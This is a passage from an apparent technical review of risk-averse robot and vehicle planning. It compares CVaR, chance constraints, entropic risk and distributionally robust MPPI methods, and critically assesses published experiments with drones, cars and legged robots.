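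Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, use one fixed set of samples throughout the search, which turns planning under uncertainty into an ordinary optimisation problem. They use CVaR to limit collisions rather than to score plans. They prove that, if the dynamics and costs are smooth enough, the solutions approach those of the true problem with probability one as the number of samples grows. They also bound the error for a finite sample, but the bound is loose, and the number of samples it requires grows with the inverse square of the error.

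They planned a simulated drone's path among uncertain obstacles with only 50 samples, then tested it on 10,000 new ones. With α = 10%, the tail contained five samples, and the drone collided in 5.6% of the tests, compared with 73.8% for a planner that ignored uncertainty. But the CVaR in the tests was slightly above the limit for three of the four values of α. Sharing samples prevents one plan from being scored on easier samples than another, but the search can still find a plan that does better on those 50 samples than on new ones.

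Importance sampling attacks the shortage of bad outcomes directly. The planner simulates them more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight. Suppose it makes plan B crash in half of its simulations instead of 2%. Each crash gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each safe run a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the matching estimator:

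min over v of { v + (1/α) Σᵢ w̃ᵢ max(Zᵢ − v, 0) }

where the w̃ᵢ are the weights after rescaling them to add up to 1. If 10 of 20 particles crash, the estimate is exactly 44.8. About three-quarters of the time, between 8 and 12 crash, and the estimate is between 33 and 63. The chance of seeing no crash at all falls from 67% to about one in a million. The catch is that the planner has to know in advance which disturbances cause crashes, and these may differ for each of the hundreds of plans it compares.

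*Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces random sampling with five simulations of each plan, with disturbances at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Each simulation uses the same percentile at every step. The planner then interpolates between the five costs at each step to get a mean and a CVaR. All plans face the same five disturbances, so chance doesn't affect their ranking.

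Compared with a planner that simulates only the average state, the new planner cut overloads from 2.5% to 0.5% of episodes on a task where pushing a machine harder earns more but risks an overload. The average cost over the worst 10% of episodes fell from −0.03 to −4.86, but the overall average cost rose from −7.17 to −5.21. On a task of keeping a shop stocked, the average cost over the worst 10% fell from 270 to 163, while the overall average more than doubled, from 63 to 141.

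Some of that extra caution comes from assuming that bad luck lasts for the whole plan. In a model of a building's battery, this assumption gave a CVaR of 303, while the true figure with independent disturbances was 8.8. Simulating only fixed percentiles can also miss rare disasters. If a crash happens only in the most extreme 2% of disturbances, the simulation at the 95th percentile does not include the crash, and plan B scores 8 every time.

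With a fast enough model, a planner can draw more samples. *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2022) extends MPPI by giving each of 1,024 plans 300 rollouts with random disturbances. One graphics card ran all 307,200 rollouts 44 times a second. The worst 10% of each plan's outcomes then consists of 30 rollouts instead of one or two. The planner adds a penalty of ten times the CVaR to any plan whose CVaR exceeds a limit.

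On a real 1/28-scale car, this reduced collisions from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap over ten laps, while the average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. In simulation, collisions fell by at least half under three kinds of disturbance, including sudden jolts that had a 2% chance of occurring at each step. A very strict limit made the car perform worse, which Yin and colleagues attribute to CVaR's inconsistency over time.

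The experiment answers the objection about speed for a compact vehicle model, but not for the large video models that need several seconds per plan. It is weaker evidence that CVaR itself helps, because ordinary MPPI used the same total number of rollouts but didn't include the disturbances in any of them. Yin and colleagues didn't test a planner that averaged the cost over the same 300 disturbed rollouts, so part of the improvement may come from simulating the disturbances rather than from CVaR.

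## Limiting the chance or severity of failure

A planner that ranks plans by CVaR still combines speed and safety in one score, so a large enough saving in time can make up for a higher risk of a crash. Another approach keeps the two apart. The designer sets a limit on the risk of failure, and the planner minimises expected cost among the plans that stay within it:

minimise E[cost] subject to P(failure) ≤ δ

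The condition on the right is a chance constraint. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places it between hard constraints, which must always hold, and soft constraints, which only discourage violations. If the noise in the model is Gaussian, it has no upper limit, so usually no plan can satisfy a hard constraint on the state.

In the race car example, plan B crashes 2% of the time. With δ = 5%, plan B satisfies the constraint, and the planner chooses it because its expected cost of 9.84 is lower than plan A's 10. With δ = 1%, plan B violates the constraint, so the planner chooses plan A. The designer now has to decide how often a crash is tolerable instead of assigning a cost to it.

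The limit still implies a penalty for crashing, which varies with the situation. If the careful plan had a cost of 1,000 instead of 10, a planner with δ = 1% would still choose it over plan B, as if a crash had a cost of more than 49,000. But below the limit, the constraint gives the planner no reason to reduce the risk further. If the designer relies on the constraint and leaves crashes out of the cost function, the planner will choose a plan with a 0.9% chance of a crash over a perfectly safe one that is slightly slower.

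The planner also has to estimate the probability of failure. With 20 particles, plan B usually has no crashes, so it passes even the 1% limit. A planner needs 299 particles without a failure to be 95% confident that a plan meets that limit.

### One limit for the whole trajectory

Some planners, including RAZER with its forbidden box, apply the limit separately at each time step. With a limit of 1% at each of 30 steps, the chance of failing at least once can be as high as 30% if no run fails at more than one step. It is at most 26% if failures at different steps are independent, and at most 1% if the same runs fail at every step.

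To keep the total chance of failure below 1%, a planner can allow 0.033% per step. This works because the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). The per-step limit is always safe but can be far too strict. If a drone's payload is heavier than expected, the drone may be too close to an obstacle for many steps in a row, and the planner counts the same failure at each of them. A finer time grid makes this worse because it divides the same 1% among more steps. Lew and colleagues warn that the planning problem can then become impossible to solve.

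They apply a single limit to the worst moment of the trajectory instead. Let G(xₜ) be the size of the violation at time t, for example the distance by which a drone has entered an obstacle, with a negative value if it is outside. The worst violation is

Z = maxₜ G(xₜ)

and the constraint P(Z > 0) ≤ α covers the whole trajectory. Each failed run counts once, however long the failure lasts.

### Counting how bad a failure is

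A chance constraint counts a scrape the same as a high-speed crash, which Yin and colleagues consider one of its main weaknesses. The constraint CVaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 accounts for severity. It is also stricter than the chance constraint. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so any plan that satisfies the CVaR constraint has a failure probability of at most α.

Suppose a car clears a barrier by 0.5 metres in 98% of runs and overshoots it by d metres in the other 2%. With α = 5%,

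CVaR = (0.02 × d − 0.03 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.4d − 0.3

The plan passes if the overshoot is at most 0.75 metres. A 5% chance constraint would accept an overshoot of any size.

In this version, clearance in ordinary runs can offset a worse crash. If the car usually cleared the barrier by 5 metres, the constraint would allow an overshoot of 7.5 metres. A designer can prevent this by setting Z to zero in every safe run and requiring the CVaR of Z to stay below a small positive number.

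CVaR constraints are also easier for an optimiser to handle. If a planner estimates the failure probability by counting failures among M samples, a small change to the plan usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient gives the search no direction. Lew and colleagues write the CVaR constraint as

αMt + Σᵢ yᵢ ≤ 0, with yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ G(xᵢₖ) − t

for every sample i and time step k. The optimiser chooses the threshold t together with the plan, and yᵢ covers the amount by which sample i's worst violation exceeds t. If G is smooth, so are all of these constraints, and standard solvers can deal with them.

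In their drone experiment, Lew and colleagues compared this method with a planner that uses Boole's inequality and approximates the state with a Gaussian. The drone carried a payload of uncertain mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The figures are medians over 30 runs.

| Risk limit | Collisions, CVaR constraint | Control effort, CVaR constraint | Collisions, Boole's inequality | Control effort, Boole's inequality |
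|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

The CVaR planner didn't achieve a better trade-off between safety and effort than the Boole planner. With a 5% limit, the Boole planner had fewer collisions and used less effort. It also used less effort whenever the two had similar collision rates. For example, it used 61.8 units at a rate of 2.3%, while the CVaR planner used 76.6 at 2.1%. Lew and colleagues call the Boole planner overly conservative because its collision rates are further below the designer's limits than the CVaR planner's.

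In a second task, a simulated car crossed paths with a pedestrian. Each pedestrian had a fixed tendency to keep walking or to avoid the car, so a dangerous encounter stayed dangerous from one step to the next. With α = 5%, the car came too close in 0.8% of tests, compared with 53.1% for a planner that ignored uncertainty. In a third task, a one-legged robot had to jump as far as possible on ground with uncertain friction. Planning with the average friction violated the slip limit half the time, while smaller values of α gave shorter jumps and kept the probability of slipping below α.

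### CVaR limits in sampling planners

MPPI has no obvious place for a constraint because it averages all its sampled sequences instead of choosing one. Yin and colleagues' risk-aware MPPI therefore turns the limit into a penalty. If the CVaR of a sequence's risk cost exceeds a bound, the planner adds ten times that CVaR to the sequence's cost.

The exponential weights make this penalty severe. With a bound of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.35, a candidate just over the bound receives a penalty of 6, which divides its weight by about 28 million. If every candidate is over the bound, the least risky ones still receive the smallest penalties, so the planner always has an action to execute.

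In simulation, the car drove 100 laps of a track 0.6 metres wide with ten obstacles on it. Under Gaussian disturbances, risk-aware MPPI had 80% fewer collisions than ordinary MPPI, with about the same lap time. The reduction on the real model car was 56%. As on the real car, ordinary MPPI planned without disturbances, so the reduction can't all be attributed to CVaR. The measure of severity is also crude, because the obstacle part of the risk cost adds 1 for every time step the car spends inside an obstacle. It therefore reflects how long a collision lasts but not how fast the car is going.

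Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, applied a similar method to a simulated robot arm that has to put a box into a partly filled slot. The box has 8.75 millimetres to spare on each side, but the robot's initial estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. The planner represents its belief about the slot with 16 particles and updates it from camera measurements. It tests 64 candidate motions against all 16 particles and scores each candidate by

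mean cost + 0.5 × CVaR of cost + 250 × max(CVaR of violation, 0)

The violation is the worst shortfall in clearance or excess in contact force during the planned motion.

The robot succeeded in 55% of trials with α = 0.5, 73% with α = 0.1 and 82% with α = 0.05. It hit the surroundings in 27% of trials with α = 0.5 and in none with the smaller values. However, Enwerem and colleagues ran only 11 trials per setting, so the rise from 55% to 82% is a difference of three trials. With 16 particles and α = 0.05, the tail is a single particle, so the planner guards against the worst case it sampled.

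They also report a 50% success rate for a "chance-constrained" planner, although 50% of 11 trials is not a whole number. That planner checks safety only at the average estimate of the slot's position and never computes a probability of failure, so its result is weak evidence of how well real chance constraints work.

Enwerem and colleagues prove that if every plan satisfies the exact CVaR constraint, the probability that any of T successive plans is unsafe is at most T × α. This again applies Boole's inequality, but to plans instead of time steps. With α = 0.1 and a new plan every 50 milliseconds, the bound reaches 100% after half a second. The controller they tested doesn't have even this guarantee, because it uses a finite number of samples and replaces the constraint with a penalty. It also took about 1.2 seconds to compute each 50-millisecond step on a single processor core.

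### A budget for bad steps

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, allow an occasional lapse in safety margin but limit how often it can happen. Their car plans with ordinary MPC and then passes each command through a filter, which changes it as little as possible to keep the car away from pedestrians. Let h be the distance to a pedestrian minus a safe distance of 3 metres. The filter tries to keep

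r = dh/dt + κh

at or above zero, so the car can approach quickly from far away but has to slow its approach as h shrinks.

A step is bad if r is less than 1. In any window of five steps, the budget allows one bad step, on which r may fall as low as −3.8. The four good steps contribute almost 1 each, which is enough to offset the bad one even if it comes last. So if the car starts the window at a safe distance, it also ends at one.

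When the budget runs out, the car switches to a more cautious filter that limits the CVaR of the shortfall in r. This filter takes 100 combinations of possible car and pedestrian positions and averages the worst 5%. Chang and colleagues tried switching as soon as the budget ran out, and also waiting until the solver failed to find a solution.

They simulated 300 runs with three pedestrians whose measured positions could be off by up to 5 metres in each direction. The car avoided all the pedestrians in 67% of runs with the ordinary filter and in 98% with the CVaR filter always on. Switching to the CVaR filter based on the budget alone gave 96%, and switching only when the solver failed gave 94%. Both switching methods took less than half the computation time of the always-on CVaR filter. They also kept the car nearer to its route, because it passed the pedestrians at an average of 7.1 to 8.3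 metres instead of 11.3.

The switching methods achieved this saving but failed two to three times as often as the CVaR filter. The ordinary filter's success rate was low partly because it treated the noisy position measurements as exact. Chang and colleagues didn't test a filter that used the average over the same 100 combinations.

### Checking the limit against real outcomes

A planner can satisfy any of these limits in its predictions and still be unsafe if those predictions are wrong. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) uses recorded drives to correct for this. The method is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin from past prediction errors without assuming the predictions are accurate.

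For each recorded session, a driving planner selects one of 15 trajectories, and the method predicts how much clearance the car will have from other road users. It then subtracts the clearance calculated from their recorded movements to find out how much the prediction overestimated it. With 150 calibration sessions and a target of 90%, the correction q is the 136th smallest of these errors. For a new session, the certified clearance is

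predicted clearance − q

and the real clearance is at least this large with a probability of 90% or more. The guarantee requires the new session to come from the same population as the calibration sessions, and the designer must not change the planner after calibration.

Chang and Ahmed tested this on 150 further sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. When they predicted clearance from a single forecast of the traffic, the correction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of trajectories had a certified clearance of zero or more. When they used the average of the worst 10% of predicted clearances (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR), the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. CVaR needs less correction because it is already a low estimate of clearance. The real clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance in 93.3% of sessions with the single forecast and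 96.7% with CVaR.

In these results, calibration provides the guarantee and CVaR makes it more useful. The number of trajectories that were certified as collision-free but overlapped another road user rose from one to three, still well within the 10% allowance. But the 90% guarantee applies to the whole population of sessions and may not hold for every city or type of road.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a car that acts on the predictions, because its actions change what happens next. Chang and Ahmed tested such a car in 50 simulated scenarios with an uncalibrated version of the rule, which overrode the original planner when the predicted margin was negative. The collision score did not change, and the average minimum clearance rose by less than 2 centimetres.

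### Field trials on rough ground

Robots have also used CVaR limits outside the laboratory. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, describe a planner for caves, rubble and other rough terrain. The robot scans its surroundings with lasers and builds a map. For each cell of the map, the planner estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a traversal cost, which combines hazards such as collisions, high steps, steep slopes and slippery ground. It assumes that this cost is Gaussian, which gives

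CVaR_α = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The factor that multiplies σ is about 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1.

A search over the map finds a long route with a low total CVaR, and MPC follows it over a shorter horizon. The planner treats cells whose CVaR exceeds a limit as obstacles. A smaller α makes obstacles larger, closes narrow openings and raises the CVaR of places the robot hasn't seen properly. As the robot gets closer and the measurements improve, σ falls and some of these places open up again.

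Because of the Gaussian assumption, this CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It responds to poor measurements, but it can't represent a cell that, like plan B, is usually safe but occasionally disastrous.

Fan and colleagues ran the planner on a wheeled robot in an abandoned subway and on a four-legged robot in a lava tube in California. The four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and reached every goal safely. Their earlier planner, which ignored uncertainty, often switched back and forth between plans as noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

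Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) used an extended version, described in *STEP*, in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces. They report that the robots planned safe paths through the course's narrow corridors, cluttered warehouse, stairs and low cave.

The trials show that CVaR planning can run on board a real robot, where it typically used about one processor core. Neither team ran the same course with both CVaR planning and planning with the mean, so we can't conclude from the trials that CVaR planning is safer. Fan and colleagues compared values of α only in simulation, on 50 random maps, where smaller values led to safer but longer routes. In the competition, the robots could also back away from steep tilts, wiggle free when stuck and crouch under low ceilings, so CVaR was only one of several reasons for their success.

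Later off-road work uses CVaR in other ways. *RoadRunner* (2024) uses it to summarise the predicted risk of each patch of ground. *EVORA* (2023) applies it to the vehicle's predicted traction, then simulates the vehicle with the resulting pessimistic value, which takes less computation than simulating each plan on many sampled traction maps. In hardware trials, avoiding unfamiliar terrain, which *EVORA* identifies through epistemic uncertainty rather than CVaR, also improved the success rate and reduced how often a person had to intervene.

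### When no plan meets the limit

If a car is already sliding towards a barrier, every available plan may break the limit. The constrained problem then has no solution, and a chance constraint provides no way to tell which plan is least bad. In the hardest tests by Chang and colleagues, the solver reported that no solution existed on 12% to 18% of steps, even in runs that ended safely, although some of these reports arose because the solver had stopped too early.

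The usual remedy is a slack variable ε, the amount of constraint violation allowed. The planner replaces the constraint G ≤ 0 with G ≤ ε and adds a penalty for ε to the cost. A solution then exists even when every plan is unsafe.

A squared penalty can lead the planner to break a limit slightly even when a safe plan is available, while a large enough penalty proportional to the violation prevents this. Suppose each unit of violation, ε, lowers the rest of the planner's objective by 2. With a penalty of 10ε², the planner minimises 10ε² − 2ε, which gives ε = 0.1. With a penalty of 10ε, it minimises 10ε − 2ε, which gives ε = 0 because the violation can't be negative. STEP uses a squared penalty, and Enwerem and colleagues use a proportional one.

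If the robot is stuck in an area rated too dangerous to cross, STEP picks a nearby safe goal and raises its risk limit in stages until it finds a way out. If it finds no path without a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can to reduce the force of the impact.

Supporters of expected cost can point out that a penalty on slack assigns a weight to failure, which the constraint was meant to avoid. The designer again has to choose a number, such as 10 or 250, and that number determines what the planner does in an emergency. However, the penalty applies only to plans that exceed the limit, so it doesn't affect the choice between plans that are safe enough.

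A planner without such a penalty needs another rule for when every option looks dangerous. In the simulated drives by Chang and Ahmed, if none of the 15 trajectories had a predicted margin of at least zero, the car followed the original planner's choice and recorded the violation, so the safety check had no influence on the car in those cases. Choosing the trajectory with the largest predicted margin would have kept safety in the decision without requiring a penalty.

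## Planning against a model that may be wrong

A limit on the chance of failure protects a car only if the planner's estimate of that chance is right. On the race car, plan B's expected cost of 9.84 is lower than plan A's 10, but plan B is the better choice only if the true crash rate is below about 2.17%. Drawing more particles can't reveal an error in the estimated crash rate, because they all come from the same dynamics model, so the evidence has to come from real driving. If the true rate is 2%, the designer would need roughly 17,500 runs of the corner to be 95% confident that it is below 2.17%.

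Averaging over the possible crash rates doesn't protect against a wrong model either. Suppose the designer thinks that 1% and 3% are equally likely. The average is 2%, so plan B's expected cost is again 9.84, as if the designer knew the rate exactly. Supporters of expected cost accept this because they think only the overall chance of a crash matters, not how it arises. Supporters of robust planning treat the predictive distribution as an estimate and want a plan that also performs well under nearby distributions. At a crash rate of 3%, plan B's expected cost is 10.76, so a planner that guards against this possibility picks plan A.

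Distributionally robust planning chooses the plan that does best under the worst distribution within a stated distance of the predicted one. The distributions within that distance form the ambiguity set.

### Entropic risk

An older approach gives similar protection without mentioning any alternative distributions. It scores a plan by its entropic risk,

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ × cost)]

where θ is a positive number and a larger θ is more cautious. The exponential gives high costs extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. For plan B with θ = 0.01, this is

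100 × log(0.98 × e^0.08 + 0.02 × e^1) = 10.97

Plan A scores 10 for every θ. Plan B's score approaches its mean of 9.84 as θ approaches zero, and it rises with θ. It passes 10 when θ is about 0.0018, so the planner picks A above that value. Plan B's score reaches 60.9 at θ = 0.1 and approaches 100, the cost of a crash, as θ grows.

For small θ, the formula expands into

mean + (θ/2) × variance + (θ²/6) × third central moment + …

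The first two terms give plan B a score of 10.67, and the third adds 0.24. The third term is positive for a plan with rare high costs and negative for one with rare low costs, so entropic risk can separate the two plans that tied under a variance penalty, both with a mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 14. At θ = 0.01, the plan that sometimes has a cost of 200 scores 103.4, and the plan that sometimes has a cost of 4 scores 102.7.

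Entropic risk also satisfies monotonicity, so it never rejects a change that might lower the cost and can't raise it. Because the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, minimising entropic risk is the same as minimising the expected value of exp(θ × cost). This is an expected cost with a steeper cost function, so it satisfies the independence axiom that CVaR violates. For example, a possible engine failure before the corner, equally likely under both plans, doesn't change which plan ranks first. Someone who favours expected cost can therefore accept entropic risk as a way of giving large losses more weight.

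The drawback of entropic risk is that θ depends on the units of cost. If the designer multiplies every cost by 10, θ has to be 10 times smaller to give the same ranking. It therefore fails positive homogeneity and isn't coherent.

### When θ is too large

If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian (LEQG) control can minimise entropic risk exactly. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) cites two of the method's founding works, Jacobson's 1973 paper and Whittle's 1990 book *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control*. The title of Jacobson's paper links the exponential cost to differential games, in which an opponent chooses the disturbances.

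With expected cost, the noise in such a system only adds a constant to the score, so it has no effect on the best action. With entropic risk, it does. Take a single state variable, and let W be the variance of the noise and S the curvature of the future cost. The LEQG controller acts as if the curvature were

S / (1 − θWS)

At θWS = 0.5, the planner gives future deviations twice the weight and corrects them more forcefully. At θWS = 1, the denominator is zero and every action has an infinite score. *RAT iLQR* (Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) uses the field's term for this, "neurotic breakdown".

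The breakdown occurs because exp(θ × cost) can grow faster than the Gaussian's tails shrink. If the cost is x² and x has a standard deviation of s, the score is finite only if θ is less than 1/(2s²). In the earlier example of two cars compared by their squared distance from the centre line, the car with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres has an expected cost of 0.34 and an entropic risk of 0.53 at θ = 1, but its score is infinite once θ reaches 2. The car with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a finite score for any θ below 50. Plan B's score is always finite because its cost can't exceed 100.

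### Entropic risk as a worst case

The link with robust planning uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q departs from the predicted distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

It is zero if the two are identical, and it rises as q gives more probability to outcomes that p considers unlikely. Entropic risk equals

max over q of { E_q[cost] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }

This is the worst expected cost over all alternative distributions, less a charge for departing from the prediction. To prove it, let M = E_p[exp(θ × cost)], and define a distribution q* that multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by exp(θ × cost)/M. Substituting q* into the definition of the divergence gives, for every q,

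E_q[cost] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = (1/θ) log M − (1/θ) KL(q‖q*)

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q = q*. The maximum is therefore (1/θ) log M, which is the entropic risk, and q* is the worst distribution.

For plan B at θ = 0.01, q* raises the crash probability from 2% to about 4.9% and the expected cost to 12.48. The divergence is 0.0151, so the penalty is 0.0151/0.01 = 1.51, and subtracting it from the expected cost gives 10.97, as before. A larger θ reduces the penalty for a given divergence, which allows a worse distribution.

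A designer can also set a limit d on the divergence instead of charging for it. The worst expected cost within that limit is

min over θ > 0 of { entropic risk + d/θ }

With d = 0.0151, the best θ for plan B is 0.01 and the result is 12.48.

A method based on KL divergence can allow for a probability that is too low, but not for an outcome that the prediction leaves out, because any q that includes an outcome with zero probability under p has infinite divergence from p. With 20 particles, none of plan B's samples contains a crash about two-thirds of the time, and the plan's estimated entropic risk is then 8 for every θ.

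### Letting the planner choose θ

Nishimura and colleagues used this result to build RAT iLQR, a model predictive controller that sets θ by itself. The designer supplies the limit d, and the planner repeats the following steps five times:

1. Draw ten values of θ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each value, approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around the current plan. Solve the resulting LEQG problem, and repeat until the plan settles.
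3. Discard any θ that causes a breakdown, and score the others by entropic risk plus d/θ.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the best three values.

This is the cross-entropy method applied to one number instead of a whole action sequence. The resulting plan is closed-loop because it includes a rule for correcting deviations. A theorem of Petersen, James and Dupuis shows that the KL limit and entropic risk are exactly equivalent, but the planner finds only a locally good solution because of the approximations in step 2.

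In simulation, a wheeled robot had to avoid a pedestrian crossing its path. The planner modelled the pedestrian's motion as a steady walk with Gaussian noise, while the simulator used a mixture of several Gaussians. Over 30 runs, RAT iLQR had no collisions, and its closest approach to the pedestrian averaged 1.26 metres. With d = 0, which reduces the planner to minimising expected cost, it collided once and its closest approach averaged 0.94 metres. PETS collided four times, even though it sampled from the true distribution.

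One collision in 30 runs is little evidence of a difference in safety, although the robust planner clearly kept a larger distance. The result for PETS may reflect a weak search, since PETS compared only 25 action sequences per round, against 500 in the original work, and planned without feedback. Nishimura and colleagues also calculated d from the true distribution, which gave RAT iLQR an advantage that real robots lack. Planning took 0.27 seconds for each 0.1-second step, which is too slow for real time.

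A second comparison tested whether choosing θ automatically is better than making it as large as possible. Neither approach led to a collision at any of three levels of model error. The automatic choice kept the robot closer to its intended path, with average deviations of 0.22, 0.25 and 0.32 metres instead of 0.36, 0.38 and 0.38. The advantage shrank as the model error grew, because the chosen θ rose from 66% to 93% of the largest feasible value.

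### Why MPPI's weights favour luck

MPPI's objective, −λ log E[exp(−cost/λ)], is entropic risk with a negative θ, equal to −1/λ. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) interprets a negative θ as risk-seeking, because variation in cost then improves the score. With λ = 100, plan B scores 9.21, below its mean, as if it crashed only 1.3% of the time. With λ = 5, it scores 8.10, and raising the cost of a crash to a million would not change that.

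Whether favouring low-cost samples is a problem depends on where the randomness comes from. MPPI perturbs its own actions to explore, and the planner can carry out any perturbation that lowers the cost, so favouring low-cost samples is then just a way of searching. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (Homburger, Messerer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for smooth problems without constraints or environmental noise, the search becomes exact as the perturbations shrink, provided the temperature λ shrinks with their variance. Halving the size of small perturbations cuts the error in the actions to roughly a quarter and the error in the cost to roughly a sixteenth.

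The planner can't choose to have a gust of wind again, yet a favourable gust still raises an action sequence's weight. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same fault in methods that infer which actions are likely, given a good outcome. In a random environment, this inference also makes lucky events more likely, so the resulting policy assumes an unrealistic degree of control over them. The paper's remedy is to keep the dynamics fixed and infer only the actions. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) calls risk-seeking "an inherent issue" for such methods, among which it includes path integral control, the family MPPI belongs to. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes a method whose effective risk-seeking increases as the average cost falls.

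MPPI's formula is risk-neutral in one special case, which helps explain the confusion. The case arises when the noise enters through the same actuators as the actions, and effort is penalized less in the directions where the noise is stronger. Under the right scaling, the formula then gives exactly the lowest expected cost that a controller with feedback can achieve, because the controller can steer the system towards the lucky trajectories and the KL penalty equals the effort this takes. With wind or other drivers, the controller cannot change the odds, however much effort it uses.

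Honda averages over the environment's noise before applying the exponential weights, which stops MPPI from favouring action sequences that scored well by luck. A cautious planner can replace the average with entropic risk. Suppose half of the sampled sequences follow plan A and half follow plan B, with λ = 2. If each sequence has a single noisy rollout, plan B gets about 73% of the total weight. If the planner first computes each plan's expected cost, plan B gets 52%. With entropic risk at θ = 0.01, it gets 38%. Risk-aware MPPI also evaluates risk before applying the weights, but uses CVaR.

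### Moving the predicted obstacles

*DR²-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard against wrong predictions to risk-aware MPPI. Its ambiguity set uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike a set based on KL divergence, this set can include distributions with outcomes that none of the samples contain. For example, if every particle places another car half a metre away, the set can include distributions in which that car is sometimes closer.

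Each obstacle has its own ambiguity set at each step of the prediction, with a radius ε. The planner scores a position by the CVaR of the shortfall in clearance. The worst distribution can spend its whole budget on the most dangerous fraction α of the samples and move each of them by ε/α. When an obstacle moves by a metre, the clearance changes by at most a metre, so

worst-case CVaR ≤ predicted CVaR + ε/α

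For rotating obstacles, the distance also includes a term for the rotation, scaled by the obstacle's size. The planner doesn't have to search for the worst distribution, so the protection takes almost no extra time. But the added term is the same for every candidate path, and Beklaryan and colleagues point out that it amounts to requiring ε/α of extra clearance. With α = 0.05, a radius ε of 9.4 centimetres becomes a margin of 1.88 metres.

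They tested the planner on a simulated 0.8-metre-long vehicle in a roundabout and on a small simulated drone flying among two others. The planner received new observations only every 0.4 seconds for the vehicle and every 0.3 seconds for the drone, so its predictions became outdated. One of the comparison planners had no ambiguity set but required the same extra clearance, 1.88 metres for the vehicle and 3 centimetres for the drone. Each planner ran 100 times per task, and the costs cover only the runs without a collision.

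| Planner | Roundabout collisions | Roundabout cost | Drone collisions | Drone cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPPI | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| MPPI with estimated collision probabilities | 24 | 6.07 | 95 | 1,190 |
| Risk-aware MPPI (CVaR) | 52 | 6.66 | 47 | 1,301 |
| Risk-aware MPPI with the extra clearance | 0 | 9.95 | 2 | 2,044 |
| DR²-MPPI with a radius of zero | 67 | 6.81 | 37 | 1,410 |
| DR²-MPPI | 0 | 7.29 | 1 | 1,721 |

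The extra clearance accounts for nearly all of the improvement in safety, with or without the ambiguity set. DR²-MPPI completed the tasks at a lower cost than the planner with the fixed margin, but it enforced the margin less strictly. In the roundabout, its smallest clearance averaged 0.77 metres, compared with 1.98 metres for the other planner. A smaller fixed margin might also have reduced the cost. CVaR contributed little here because, with ten samples and α = 0.05, it equals the worst sample.

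On real drones, DR²-MPPI had no collisions in five runs, while every other planner tested collided in at least three. Beklaryan and colleagues did not include the fixed-margin planner in these flights, so the results show that extra clearance helps, but not that DR²-MPPI's way of calculating it is better than using a fixed margin.

### Using recorded model errors

The ambiguity set can also cover errors in the model of the car itself. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRCC-LPVMPC*, plan with a simplified vehicle model that is fast to solve but inaccurate near the limits of tyre grip. They record the differences between its predictions and the measured states, and keep replacing old differences with new ones as the car drives. The planner then requires the chance of entering an obstacle's safety region to stay below a limit δ for every distribution within a Wasserstein radius ε of the recorded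 errors. This takes the form

CVaR of the violation + ε/δ ≤ 0

so the radius again acts as extra clearance, divided by the tolerated probability of failure.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car at 1:43 scale. Without disturbances, the ordinary controller, which lacks the robust constraint, passed the obstacles with an average clearance of only 2 to 3 millimetres. When they added random position errors of up to 5 millimetres, it collided in all 40 trials. The robust controller kept an average clearance of 15 to 35 millimetres, depending on the settings, and avoided the obstacles despite the disturbances. It needed about 10 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the ordinary controller. In a road test with a 1:5-scale car, the ordinary controller hit a box and the robust one drove around it.

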